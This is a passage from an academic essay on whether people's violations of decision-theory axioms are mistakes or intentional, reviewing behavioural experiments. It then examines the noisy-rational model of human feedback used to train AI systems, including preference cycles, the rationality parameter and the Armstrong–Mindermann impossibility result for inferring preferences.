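Gamble 1 gives a 62% chance of winning at least €9, and Gamble 2 gives a 58% chance. Both give a 20% chance of €30. Stochastic dominance therefore requires her to choose Gamble 1. But if she chooses it and the number falls in the last column, she wins nothing and knows that Gamble 2 would have paid €30. If she chooses Gamble 2, she can miss out on at most €21.

Whether regret should change her choice depends on how fast it grows with the amount she misses. She misses €7.62 on average with Gamble 1 and €7.98 with Gamble 2, so if regret is proportional to the amount, Gamble 1 is still better. If regret instead grows with the square of the amount, missing €30 hurts nine times as much as missing €10. Average regret is then about 195 for Gamble 1 and 122 for Gamble 2, which gives her a reason to choose Gamble 2, even though it is dominated. In 1992, Graham Loomes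 and two colleagues offered 90 participants a version of this problem with smaller prizes, and 42% chose the dominated gamble.

Regret can produce circular preferences as well. In another of the problems, the three gambles pay as follows:

| | 40% of numbers | 30% of numbers | 30% of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 3 | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Gamble 4 | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Gamble 5 | €9 | €9 | €9 |

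Someone might choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 to avoid getting €5 when she could have had €14. She might choose Gamble 5 over Gamble 4 to avoid getting €3 when she could have had €9. But she might also choose Gamble 3 over Gamble 5 to avoid getting €9 when she could have had €24, so her choices form a cycle. In an earlier experiment with half these amounts in pounds, 21% of 100 people made these three choices.

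The same feeling may lie behind Allais's choices. Someone who turns down a certain $500,000 for a gamble and draws the one losing ticket in a hundred knows that gambling lost them the money. If they lose in the second choice, they can tell themselves that they would probably have lost with the other option too.

Economists disagree about whether avoiding regret is rational. Those who think it is can say that regret is a harm like any other, so winning nothing after passing up €30 is a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. Once the description of the outcomes includes regret, Gamble 1 no longer dominates Gamble 2, just as a fuller description made the dinner guest's choices consistent. Their opponents can reply that the woman who picks Gamble 2 accepts a lower chance of winning to avoid a feeling that she could overcome. Gilboa's test avoids this dispute because it depends only on whether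 she would still choose Gamble 2 after understanding what dominance requires.

### Counting intentional violations

Herweg and colleagues put this question to 349 people, mostly undergraduates, in Bonn in November 2022. Their 2024 paper, on whether people would delegate their choices to someone who decides rationally for them, has the same participants and main results, so it does not independently confirm the 2026 paper.

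They kept the three stages of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment but changed much else. They tested only four axioms (stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence), left out the controls, and called the rules "choice assistants". Participants had two opportunities to violate each axiom. For 237 of them, the display showed which outcomes of the two gambles went together, so that they could see what they might regret. In the final stage, all participants reviewed all their decisions, grouped by axiom, including those who had refused an axiom and those who had obeyed it.

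Fewer participants accepted the axioms when no absurd rules were included for comparison. Of these 237 participants, 83% accepted dominance, 68% transitivity, 54% consistency and only 40% branch independence. As in the earlier experiment, accepting an axiom did not predict obeying it. Participants violated 41% of the axioms they had accepted and 39% of those they had rejected.

Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the participant ends by endorsing the axiom and obeying it. They call it intentional if she ends by rejecting the axiom and still violating it. With 237 participants and four axioms, they had 948 cases to classify:

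- In 561 cases, the participant never violated the axiom.
- In 167, she violated it intentionally.
- In 73, she violated it by mistake.
- In the remaining 147, her behaviour had no clear interpretation. For example, she might endorse the axiom at the end and continue to violate it.

The 167 intentional violations make up nearly 70% of the 240 clear cases, but 43% of all 387 cases in which a participant violated an axiom at some stage. Herweg and colleagues also classified the participants. Of the 107 whose behaviour was clear across all four axioms, 55 committed only intentional violations, 26 made only mistakes and 26 committed no violations. The other 130 did not fit any of these groups.

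Their definitions classify participants who violated the axiom and then changed nothing by whether they had accepted an assistant at the start. Those who refused it count as violating the axiom intentionally, while those who accepted it go into the unclear group. Participants count as having made a mistake only if they changed a choice. This matters because in about 70% of the intentional cases, the participant had refused the axiom at the start and never took it up. Herweg and colleagues regard these as the clearest examples of intentional violation, since the participants saw what the axiom required and were free to adopt it. Some surely did reject it, but others may have liked making their own choices, or expected to follow the axiom without help. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that, for these reasons, refusing a rule is hard to interpret.

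### Why the two experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in who may revise. Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider an axiom only if they had accepted it and then violated it, and Humphrey and Kruse have criticised them for leaving out everyone who rejected the axiom at the start. When Herweg and colleagues excluded such people from their own data, the intentional share of clear violations fell from 45% to 13% for dominance, from 91% to about 63% for branch independence, and from around three-quarters to a little under half for transitivity and consistency. So among people who accept an axiom at the start, mistakes are at least as common as intentional violations for three of the four axioms.

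This does not explain everything. Herweg and colleagues also gave 112 of their participants the simple display that Nielsen and Rehbeck had used, which lists each gamble's prizes and probabilities without showing which outcomes go together. In the 2024 version of the paper, they analysed these participants' answers by Nielsen and Rehbeck's method. Participants changed their choices to fit the axiom in 11% of 95 conflicts, dropped the axiom in 36% and kept both in 52%. The two studies differed most on transitivity, where Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had changed their choices in 66% of 41 conflicts and these participants did so in none of 42.

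The way the gambles were displayed had a large effect on whether people violated dominance. When the simple list put the prizes in order, it was obvious that Gamble 1 was better, and none of the 112 participants violated the axiom. With the other displays, 52% violated it at least once. Both regret and confusion could explain this, since the displays that show what a person might miss out on also make dominance harder to see. Confusion is probably the better explanation for people who had accepted dominance at the start, because most of those whose violations were clear enough to classify corrected themselves.

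For the other three axioms, people were about as likely to stand by their violations with the simple list as with the displays that showed which outcomes went together. With the simple list, 71% to 87% of clear violations were intentional, compared with 73% to 91% with the other displays. People who could not see which outcomes went together could hardly have been trying to avoid a particular regret. So although regret is a possible reason to violate an axiom, it probably does not explain most of the violations that these participants stood by.

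The control axioms could also have contributed. Any sensible rule looks good beside one that reverses people's preferences, which may be why Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants accepted the real axioms so readily. They may then have been reluctant to give them up. Benjamin and colleagues have objected that stating an axiom as a plausible general rule is already an argument for it, and that participants heard no argument against it. But without the controls, it is impossible to tell how many of the Bonn participants accepted an assistant out of politeness or laziness.

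The two experiments also differed in language, gambles, the diagrams for most of the axioms, and whether people reviewed their violations one at a time or together. People who see that they have broken a rule twice may conclude that they don't believe in it, but they may treat each violation as a slip if they see only one at a time. No one has varied these features separately with the same gambles, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

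The disagreement over transitivity matters most for models of human feedback, because the noisy-rational model relies on transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to Bayle and colleagues, these are the two axioms people regard as binding, which favours the model. But the Bonn participants stood by most of their clear violations of transitivity. These results could both hold if people regard a cycle in their preferences as a mistake when one option is plainly better, but defend or at least tolerate it when the options are close and each has some advantage. An annotator comparing several good answers, one clearer, one more thorough and one more cautious, would then have little reason to call her own cycle a mistake.

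## Whether reflection makes preferences more consistent

In the Ohio and Bonn experiments, people reconsidered their choices with an axiom on the screen. Someone who wants to be consistent should be able to notice and remove some of her contradictions without this reminder, given more time or a second attempt at the same question. People do tend to become more consistent when they choose repeatedly between gambles or compare prices. But in other experiments, thinking harder made people's preferences more circular, or led them to choose things they liked less afterwards.

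### Understanding a rule and accepting it

The understanding/acceptance principle, that people who understand a norm better are more likely to follow it, comes from Slovic and Tversky's 1974 study. Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, used it to test norms. If people move towards a norm as they come to understand it, those who broke it had probably misunderstood the problem, but if they understand it and still ignore it, it may be the wrong norm for that problem. Researchers can test this by explaining the arguments for a norm and seeing whether people then follow it, or by checking whether more able and more reflective people already do.

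The second method relies on the finding in intelligence research that people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. If the people who do best on other tasks keep giving an answer that the psychologist counts as wrong, the psychologist may be mistaken about which answer is right.

On most reasoning tasks, students with higher scores on a university admissions test were more likely to follow the standard rules. In two studies, one of about 180 students and the other of about 530, they were better at judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was hard to believe (correlations of .47 and .41). They were also more likely to give a large survey of car owners more weight than one friend's vivid story (.35 and .38). They were only slightly less likely to judge a decision by how it happened to turn out (.17).

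The understanding/acceptance principle failed on some probability problems. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone picked at random tests positive. Out of 1,000 people, one ill person and about 50 healthy people would test positive, so the chance that this person is ill is just under 2%. Students who answered "over 90%" had higher cognitive ability than those who answered "under 10%", and explaining the standard solution did not strongly shift answers towards it. Since the problem states that the person was picked at random, the arithmetic is hard to dispute, so the failure seems to count against the principle more than against the standard solution. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, argues that there is little evidence that anyone can successfully use the principle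 to decide between competing norms.

These tasks mostly concern beliefs, but *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) applied a similar test to preferences. Participants chose between saving 225 lives out of 300 and saving 230 out of 920. The second option saves five more people but a much smaller proportion, and the proportion influenced people's preferences. On reflection, most agreed that it was wrong to give up lives for a higher percentage. People who scored as "rational" thinkers also chose the higher percentage less often. Still, a participant who changes her mind may do so because she cares about the five extra lives, without any particular interest in consistency.

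The principle holds less well for the axiom of independence, as experiments by Slovic and Tversky and by Nielsen and Rehbeck showed. Cognitive ability is also a poor proxy for a higher-order preference, since an able student may follow a rule because she finds it easy, without caring much whether she follows it.

### Choosing again

The simplest way to find out whether people correct themselves is to ask them the same question again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, gave 308 people in Britain and Germany 15 menus of gambles, five times each, without telling them any results in between. One of the 75 decisions counted for payment. Participants could decline to choose, but if that decision was the one that counted, they had to choose at the end and pay 50 cents or pence.

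Two of the menus tested independence together. The first offered these gambles:

B1: a 45% chance of €20, a 30% chance of €10, otherwise nothing

B2: a 35% chance of €24, a 40% chance of €9, otherwise nothing

Both are worth €12 on average. The second menu had the same gambles with every chance of winning halved. Someone who prefers B1 in the first menu should prefer the halved version of B1 in the second.

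In the last round, 57.5% of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking of the gambles, and 40% made choices that also fitted expected utility theory. Both figures were nearly double those in the first round. People cannot have improved simply by remembering their earlier answers, since repeating those answers would have repeated the contradictions. Participants chose faster by the end, and those who became consistent had higher cognitive ability than those who did not.

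These people may have worked out what they already wanted, or they may have adopted a simple rule, such as avoiding the gamble with the highest chance of winning nothing, to get through 75 decisions with less effort. Such a rule makes choices consistent whether or not it reflects anything the person cared about beforehand.

Some of the remaining variation may not be error. A person who picks B1 three times and B2 twice may consider them equally good. Almost any inconsistency can be explained as a tie, as Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959, so Dohmen and Gerasimou required each person's ties to fit one ranking across all 15 menus. About a quarter of participants passed this test over the whole experiment, and about half of those had at least one tie.

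People also sometimes vary their choices on purpose. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) reanalyses an experiment by Feldman and Rehbeck in which participants could let chance decide between gambles. Of 144 participants, 56 did so in more than half of their 79 decisions. Asking these 56 to think again would not necessarily make their choices more consistent, because they had deliberately let chance decide.

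Reflection also seems to improve consistency less than experience does. In 2006 Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker gave people repeated Allais-type choices. Participants' choices moved further towards expected utility when they could see how their gambles turned out than when they could only think about them. People who see the outcomes learn something about the gambles, so their later choices are not the product of reflection alone.

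Other researchers have let people revise particular answers. Breig and Feldman (2024), in *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions*, investigated whether people's choices between gambles seem random because of mistakes that they will correct. Yu and two colleagues (2021) studied price lists, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options as the terms gradually change, and contradicts herself if she switches back and forth. Herweg and colleagues conclude from these and similar studies that reconsidering earlier choices tends to make them more consistent with expected utility.

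### Twenty seconds to buy petrol

Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023), in *Fast, Then Slow*, recorded people changing their minds within a single decision. Participants had a fixed budget for buying petrol and kept whatever they did not spend, so they wanted the lowest price per litre. They saw only the quantity and the total price of each offer. Suppose the screen shows:

A: 2 litres for €2.80

B: 3 litres for €3.99

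C: 2 litres for €3.00

B is the cheapest per litre, but seeing that takes some arithmetic, while A is immediately recognizable as better than C. Marketing researchers have known since the 1980s that adding an option like C makes people more likely to choose A. This attraction effect, as they call it, violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Participants had 20 seconds and could change their choice as often as they liked. The computer picked one of those seconds at random and paid them according to the choice they had selected at that moment, so they had a reason to click early and to switch as soon as they saw something better. In the first experiment, with 111 people, participants first clicked after about five seconds, and those who clicked again did so after about nine. After adjusting for price differences, the lead of options like A over options like B rose to about 25 percentage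 points and then fell almost to zero. In a second experiment, with 198 people from the general population, it fell to about a third of its peak.

More time clearly helped these people follow the axiom, even though nobody had mentioned it to them. But they could also calculate which option was better and gain money by choosing it. Reflection removed the influence of context when one option was better, but much of the attraction effect remained when A and B cost the same per litre. That case is the most like Joe's at the cafeteria counter, where no calculation favours either option.

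People can make the same pattern of choices by mistake in one setting and because of what they want in another, so an inconsistency they would correct in an arithmetic problem may not be an error in their tastes. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people, comparing choices between real gambles with tasks that looked like gambles but involved no risk and had an objectively best answer. Two familiar patterns appeared in both: avoiding small risks, and reversing a preference when the odds of both gambles shrink by the same factor. However, some participants had mistaken the riskless tasks for gambles. Among people who understood them, the patterns were much weaker in the riskless tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles.

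### Thinking too much about jam

*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Lee, Amir and Ariely, 2009) reports that deliberation can make choices less consistent. In five experiments, people chose between pairs of products, and the researchers looked for circular preferences. Some conditions encouraged people to rely on their feelings, for example by showing the products in colour instead of black and white, or by occupying some of their attention with a number to remember. People who relied more on their feelings had more consistent preferences.

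A likely explanation is that people who go by feeling give a product roughly the same value whatever it appears beside, whereas people who deliberate can settle each comparison for a different reason, like the woman choosing between three flats. Repetition may help because, by the fifth time she sees the same options, she may have decided how much each reason matters to her.

These experiments give only indirect support to Stanovich's claim about conflicts between levels of preference. People can choose between two products without criticising their own desires, and Lee and his colleagues did not compare people who had such conflicts with people who did not. To test Stanovich's claim, researchers could recruit shoppers who wish they cared less about price, remind half of them of that wish, and count how often each group's choices are circular.

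Deliberation can lower the quality of people's judgments as well as their consistency. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked from very good to very bad. Students who simply rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of .55. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam hardly agreed with the experts (.11). In a second study, students who analysed their reasons for choosing university courses were less likely to choose the ones that former students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler think people write down whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then change their opinion to match what they have written.

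A student who disagrees with an expert about jam has not made a mistake, because she is judging what she likes. A later study by Wilson and colleagues (1993) is better evidence because it used people's own satisfaction as the standard. Students chose a poster to take home, and those who had first analysed the reasons for their preferences were less happy with it a few weeks later.

Giving reasons can also help. In 1997 Winston Sieck and Frank Yates had people write about a decision before making it, which made them less sensitive to whether the problem described the same outcomes as gains or as losses. Writing can help a person see that the two descriptions are equivalent, but a preference between jams involves no such equivalence. A person with a strong desire to have reasons for her preferences might therefore become more consistent about gambles and worse at picking posters.

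### Signing up for the gym

Economists often study commitment contracts, in which a person agrees to lose money if she fails to do something, to see whether people act on their higher-order preferences. In a study by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), a bank in the Philippines offered smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months. They got the money back only if a urine test then showed that they had stopped smoking. About 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. Smokers offered the account, whether or not they signed up, were about three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not offered it. A surprise test at twelve months, when no money was at stake, found a similar difference.

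These smokers wanted to stop smoking, but the contract alone does not show that they wanted to stop wanting to smoke. The smoker who would take a pill to remove his craving would still refuse this account if he thought the craving would last. If he expected it to fade after a few months, the account would serve the same purpose as the pill, but slowly and unpleasantly. So someone with a higher-order preference may refuse a contract. A person can also sign one without having a higher-order preference, if her first-order preferences conflict over time. For example, today she may want to exercise next month, but expect that she will then want to stay at home.

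Carrera, Royer, Stehr and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, cast doubt on whether signing shows even this much. They offered contracts to 1,292 gym members. A member could, for example, choose between $80 whatever she did and $80 only if she went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the usual explanation for choosing it is that she wants to pressure her future self. Many members chose such contracts, and the contracts increased attendance.

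But the researchers also offered contracts that paid only if the member went to the gym less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. They can hardly have wanted to do both. Some may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have thought it polite or sensible to accept what a researcher suggested. Accepting only the contract to go more is better evidence of a wish to change, although some members may have done that by mistake too.

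Another result counts against the usual explanation. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their lack of self-control, fewer of them wanted contracts, although this awareness should make a commitment more attractive. It can also make a person realise that she will probably miss the target and lose the money, so some of those who refused may have wanted to exercise as much as those who accepted.

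A better test would offer people a way to change what they want. Researchers could tell gym members that a contract penalising absence and coaching meant to make exercise more enjoyable would increase attendance by the same amount, then let them pay for either one. Someone who paid extra for the coaching would care about more than how often she went. She might only want to avoid the unpleasantness of going unwillingly, but on the smoker's ranking that is a good basis for a higher-order preference. Researchers could also offer coaching to make exercise less enjoyable, to identify people who would accept any offer.

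### Slips, new preferences and appearances

Suppose a woman gives contradictory answers about what she prefers, then thinks again and removes the contradiction. She may have corrected a mistake. She may have had no settled preference and formed one while thinking. Or she may have noticed that her answers looked foolish and made them match. Her answers are equally consistent in all three cases, but they reveal what she already preferred only in the first.

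An experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) shows how easily people can be consistent without a prior preference. The researchers asked students whether they would buy each of several products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although the arbitrary number shifted their prices, almost all of them offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball.

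Asking people how sure they are does not identify slips reliably either. Bernheim and colleagues found that people often reported low confidence in a choice without thinking they could have chosen better. Some were unsure whether the gamble would pay off, and others thought the options were nearly equal.

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying what people see when they choose again. Researchers would first ask each person the same questions on several days, to find out which way she leans and how much her answers vary. Later they would ask again, showing only some people their earlier answers and randomly deciding which of two relevant reasons each person reads first. Weeks afterwards, someone unconnected with the experiment would give everyone new choices that turn on the same preference. The explanations predict different results:

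| | Corrected slip | New preference | Wish to appear consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she change her answer even when she cannot see the old one? | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Does the new answer depend on which reason she read first? | Little | Often | Little |
| Does it match her usual answer from before? | Yes | Not reliably | Not reliably |
| Does it predict her new choices weeks later? | Yes | If it lasts | Not reliably |

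The new choices are needed because people sometimes defend choices they never made, so someone's explanation of her revised answer would not show that she means it. She should also be able to say she has no preference, since forcing her to choose could create the contradiction she later removes. Even this design would not detect someone who remembers her earlier answers and wants to see herself as consistent.

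Even when someone revises her choices, a higher-order preference may have had nothing to do with it. The people who bought petrol wanted to save money, and the people who chose among gambles may have wanted to finish. To connect revision with a wish to be rational, researchers would have to ask people well beforehand how much they mind contradicting themselves, then see whether those who mind most are the ones who correct themselves when nobody is checking.

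## Modelling feedback as noisy rational choice

Psychologists can question the same person on several days to find out which of her answers were slips. Developers who train AI systems on many thousands of judgements need a quicker method, so they usually rely on the noisy-rational model. It has a good mathematical justification, and developers can use it to learn from many kinds of behaviour at once. But the justification assumes that each person has a reward function, and developers cannot establish how a person's choices relate to what she wants just by observing more of them.

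### Good enough on average

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the model from the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best one. Jeon and colleagues describe a satisficer by her average shortfall, ε, the difference between the best available reward and the reward she gets on average.

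Suppose an annotator chooses among three answers worth 2, 1 and 0 points, and averages 1.5 points. Her shortfall is 0.5, but many patterns of choice would produce it:

| Pattern | Picks the 2-point answer | Picks the 1-point answer | Picks the 0-point answer | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never picks the worst | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Never picks the middle one | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.81 |
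| Noisy-rational | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 1.30 |

Entropy measures how uncertain an observer is about what the annotator will pick next. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, the observer should choose the pattern with the highest entropy among those that fit what he knows. Any other pattern would imply something he doesn't know. The first row, for example, implies that the annotator never makes the worst mistake, which doesn't follow from her average.

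To find this pattern in general, let p_i be the probability that she picks option i, which has reward r_i. The problem is to maximise −Σ p_i·log p_i while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1 and the average reward, Σ p_i·r_i, at its known value. The standard method gives each of these two constraints a multiplier, here α and β, and sets the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

−log p_i − 1 + α + β·r_i = 0

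Solving for p_i shows that it is proportional to exp(β·r_i). Since the probabilities must add up to 1:

p_i = exp(β·r_i) / Σ exp(β·r_j)

With two options, this is the formula developers use for comparisons. The rationality parameter β takes whatever value produces the right average, about 0.83 in the example, and a smaller shortfall gives a larger β.

With only two answers, the average reward already determines the probabilities, so entropy adds nothing to the derivation. If A is worth one point, B is worth none, and the annotator averages 0.73, she must be picking A 73% of the time, which makes β about 1. Developers then use the same β for every other pair, which the derivation does not support. If she also averaged 0.27 points below the better answer's reward on a pair whose rewards differed by ten points, her β for that pair would be about 0.36.

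Maximum entropy is also a rule for an observer who knows nothing about the errors except the average loss they cause. Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments found that people overprice bets with large prizes. By the same principle, an observer who knows this should add it as a further constraint, which would give a different model.

### One reward behind many kinds of behaviour

A better argument for the noisy-rational model is its generality. Jeon and colleagues show that developers can treat almost any behaviour as a choice if they specify two things: the options the person could have chosen, and what each option would mean for the AI system's own behaviour. For a robot that moves around a house, some of the cases are:

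| Feedback | Options | What the chosen option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two routes on the screen | The route she picks |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have shown | The route she shows |
| Correction | Every push she could have given the robot | The robot's route, bent smoothly through its new position |
| Switching off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Stopping here or carrying on |

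Suppose the robot can go round a rug, over its edge or straight across it. If the owner cares about the rug, these routes are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to her. If she cares only about speed, they are worth 0, 1 and 2. The robot starts by giving each of these two reward functions a probability of 1/2 and assumes that β is 1.

1. The robot offers the owner a choice between going round and going straight across, and she picks going round. The probability of this is 88% if she cares about the rug and 12% if she cares about speed, so the odds become about 7 to 1 that she cares about the rug.
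2. She demonstrates a route, again going round. She had three routes to choose from, so the probabilities are 67% and 9%. The odds rise to about 55 to 1.
3. The robot heads straight across and she pushes it onto the route round the rug. If her possible pushes lead to the same three routes, the odds rise to about 400 to 1.

Developers could combine feedback on a chatbot in the same way. They could treat an answer that an annotator writes as a choice from all the answers she could have written, and an edit to an answer as a correction.

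Thinking about the alternatives can also prevent overly literal readings. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. People may also reveal preferences without meaning to. If a carpet lies on the shortest path through a house and shows no wear, the residents have probably been avoiding it.

Multiplying the odds assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. If the owner walks round the rug out of habit, all three of her responses may reflect that habit, and odds of 400 to 1 would be far too high. Jeon and colleagues found in simulations that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later, and that using both worked better than demonstrations alone. But their simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment supports combining feedback and does not test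 the model's account of error.

### Reward or reliability

Rearranging the formula for comparisons gives the reward gap that developers infer when an annotator picks A over B with probability P:

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β)·log(P / (1 − P))

If she picks A 73% of the time, the gap is about 1 when β is 1 and about 0.33 when β is 3. She may care a fair amount about the difference and judge carelessly, or care little and judge carefully. More comparisons would make the 73% estimate more precise, but both explanations would still fit the data equally well.

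Setting β to 1 for every question does no harm if the true β is constant, but it can reverse a ranking if β varies. Suppose annotators pick a funny answer over a dull one 95% of the time, but an accurate answer over an inaccurate one only 73% of the time, because factual errors are hard to spot. Developers who set β to 1 will infer that humour is worth 2.9 points and accuracy 1 point. If the two values simply add up, they will train the chatbot to prefer a funny, inaccurate answer to a dull, accurate one. But if β is really 1 for humour and 0.25 for accuracy, accuracy is worth about 4 points, and the annotators would rather have the dull, accurate answer.

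Asking annotators to compare those two answers directly would not help, because they still could not see the factual error. Developers need outside information about how reliable people are at each kind of question. They could get it by planting errors in answers and counting how many annotators notice them.

### A circle of answers

Now suppose that an annotator picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70% of the time. A 70% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 at β = 1. The three gaps would have to be:

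r(A) − r(B) = 0.85

r(B) − r(C) = 0.85

r(C) − r(A) = 0.85

No rewards satisfy all three equations, because the left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 2.55. The best fit makes all three rewards equal. The fitted model then predicts that, in every pair, she will pick each answer half the time. Developers would get the same rewards for an annotator who was indifferent between the answers.

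If she judged each pair 100 times, her choices do not look like coin tosses, because an annotator who was indifferent would have only about one chance in 25,000 of picking A over B at least 70 times. A ranking that changes at random from day to day could not produce her choices either. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of her three preferences, so the three percentages could add up to at most 200%, and hers add up to 210%. For the same reason, a group of annotators with different but consistent rankings could not produce this pattern. At least some of the time, the ranking must depend on which pair is on the screen.

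Such cycles can occur when different qualities decide different comparisons, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods. Direct preference optimisation, the most popular method that skips the separate reward model, uses the same formula and so has the same difficulty. Nash learning from human feedback drops the reward function and instead looks for a way of answering that people would prefer to any other at least half the time. For this annotator, that means giving A, B and C a third of the time each. A chatbot that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C in 70% of comparisons.

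Nash learning preserves the cycle, which is right if the annotator stands by all three preferences but wrong if she would call one of them a mistake. The noisy-rational model replaces the cycle with a three-way tie, which is not quite what she would want in either case. Correcting one preference would produce a ranking such as A over B over C.

### The same behaviour and the opposite goal

These examples suggest that developers may need a better model of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that developers cannot learn such a model from data alone, however much they have.

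They suppose that an observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. He wants to split this behaviour into two parts. The reward function, R, specifies what she wants. The planner, p, is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her skill, bias and carelessness. A pair of planner and reward fits if p(R), the result of applying the planner to the reward, is exactly what she does. Unfortunately, very different pairs fit:

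| Planner | Reward | What it implies about her |
|---|---|---|
| A fairly competent planner, p | R | She wants R and usually gets it |
| The opposite planner, −p | −R | She wants the reverse of R and keeps defeating herself |
| Takes whatever pays most at once | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Ignores rewards and behaves as she does | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |

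The second pair fits because of how Armstrong and Mindermann define the opposite planner. It does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function:

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Replacing R with −R in the upper line gives the lower line, whose right-hand side is the person's actual behaviour. The noisy-rational model has a simple version of this problem, because its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap. An annotator who thinks A is one point better than B and has a β of 1 picks A 73% of the time, as does one who thinks B is one point better and has a β of −1. Developers rule out the second case by assuming β is positive.

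When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and a reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both.

1. To turn a program for the first pair into one for the second, a programmer need only add two minus signs. The two pairs are therefore about equally simple.
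2. Any pair that fits contains enough information to generate the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The last two pairs consist of that description and a few extra lines, so they are close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible account of her is probably more complex, because it must also specify how much of each choice is bias. For Ariely's students, whose offers for a keyboard depended on an arbitrary number, it would have to add what the keyboard was really worth to each of them.

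They prove the first two parts for any programming language in which a few basic operations are short. Someone could design a language with a very short name for the sensible pair, but only by already knowing which pair that is. They only conjecture the third part, arguing from the complexity of human biases. The first part alone shows that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

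*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares such pairs with two scientific theories that make identical predictions. No data will change the relative probability of the theories, and a scientist who only wants predictions can use either. But an assistant also has to act on the person's reward function, and it would do her great harm if it acted on the negative of the true one.

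Asking her what she wants does not solve the problem, because her answer is also behaviour that the observer has to interpret. A person who systematically defeats her own goals would also say the opposite of what she wanted, so the observer must assume that her statements are roughly reliable before he can learn from them.

An observer might instead look inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and calling with a very strong hand. She may want Bob's money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could find out her goal by checking whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if he could tell what the parts of the program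 represented. Neuroscientists would likewise have to establish what brain activity represents before they could read a goal from it.

### Which assumption, and whether a wish to be rational supplies it

An observer who wants to recover someone's preferences must therefore assume something about what she is likely to want or how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative and compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is loose, since what a person wants is a fact about her, but any such assumption does include a standard for when she is doing well or badly by her own preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, and conclude that people must already share some such assumptions.

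The noisy-rational model is one such assumption, and a strong one. It assumes that people do better than chance, that they make fewer errors when the gap in reward is larger, and that nothing else affects the error rate. With β fixed, it determines all the rewards up to an added constant. Weaker assumptions, such as that people seldom want to be in pain or that they mostly mean what they say, would rule out fewer reward functions but are less likely to be false.

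A defender of the noisy-rational model might look for the missing assumption in the annotator's higher-order preferences. An annotator who wants to be rational would reject any account of her preferences in which she wants the opposite of everything she pursues.

However, the observer has to learn about her wish to be rational from what she says and does. That evidence also fits the opposite account, in which she wants to be irrational and her self-defeating planner makes her claim otherwise. He can dismiss this account only by assuming that her claims about herself are reliable, which is the kind of assumption the wish was supposed to supply.

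People's judgements of their own rationality also vary too much to settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that these judgements differ across cultures and individuals, and that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions. An observer who relied on a person's own judgements would infer different reward functions depending on how the observer asked.

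Even the most basic assumption, that β is positive, does not require people to want to be rational. Frankfurt's wanton can be good at getting what it wants. Conversely, someone may badly want to be rational and still often pick the wrong answer because she is tired.

The observer can use the wish once he assumes that people's considered statements are fairly reliable. He can apply Gilboa's test and treat the choices she disowns as errors, which may rule out many pairs of planner and reward that her choices alone would allow. But the test will not always classify as errors the choices that the noisy-rational model treats as errors, since many participants in the Bonn experiment stood by their violations of transitivity.

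### When the assumption is wrong

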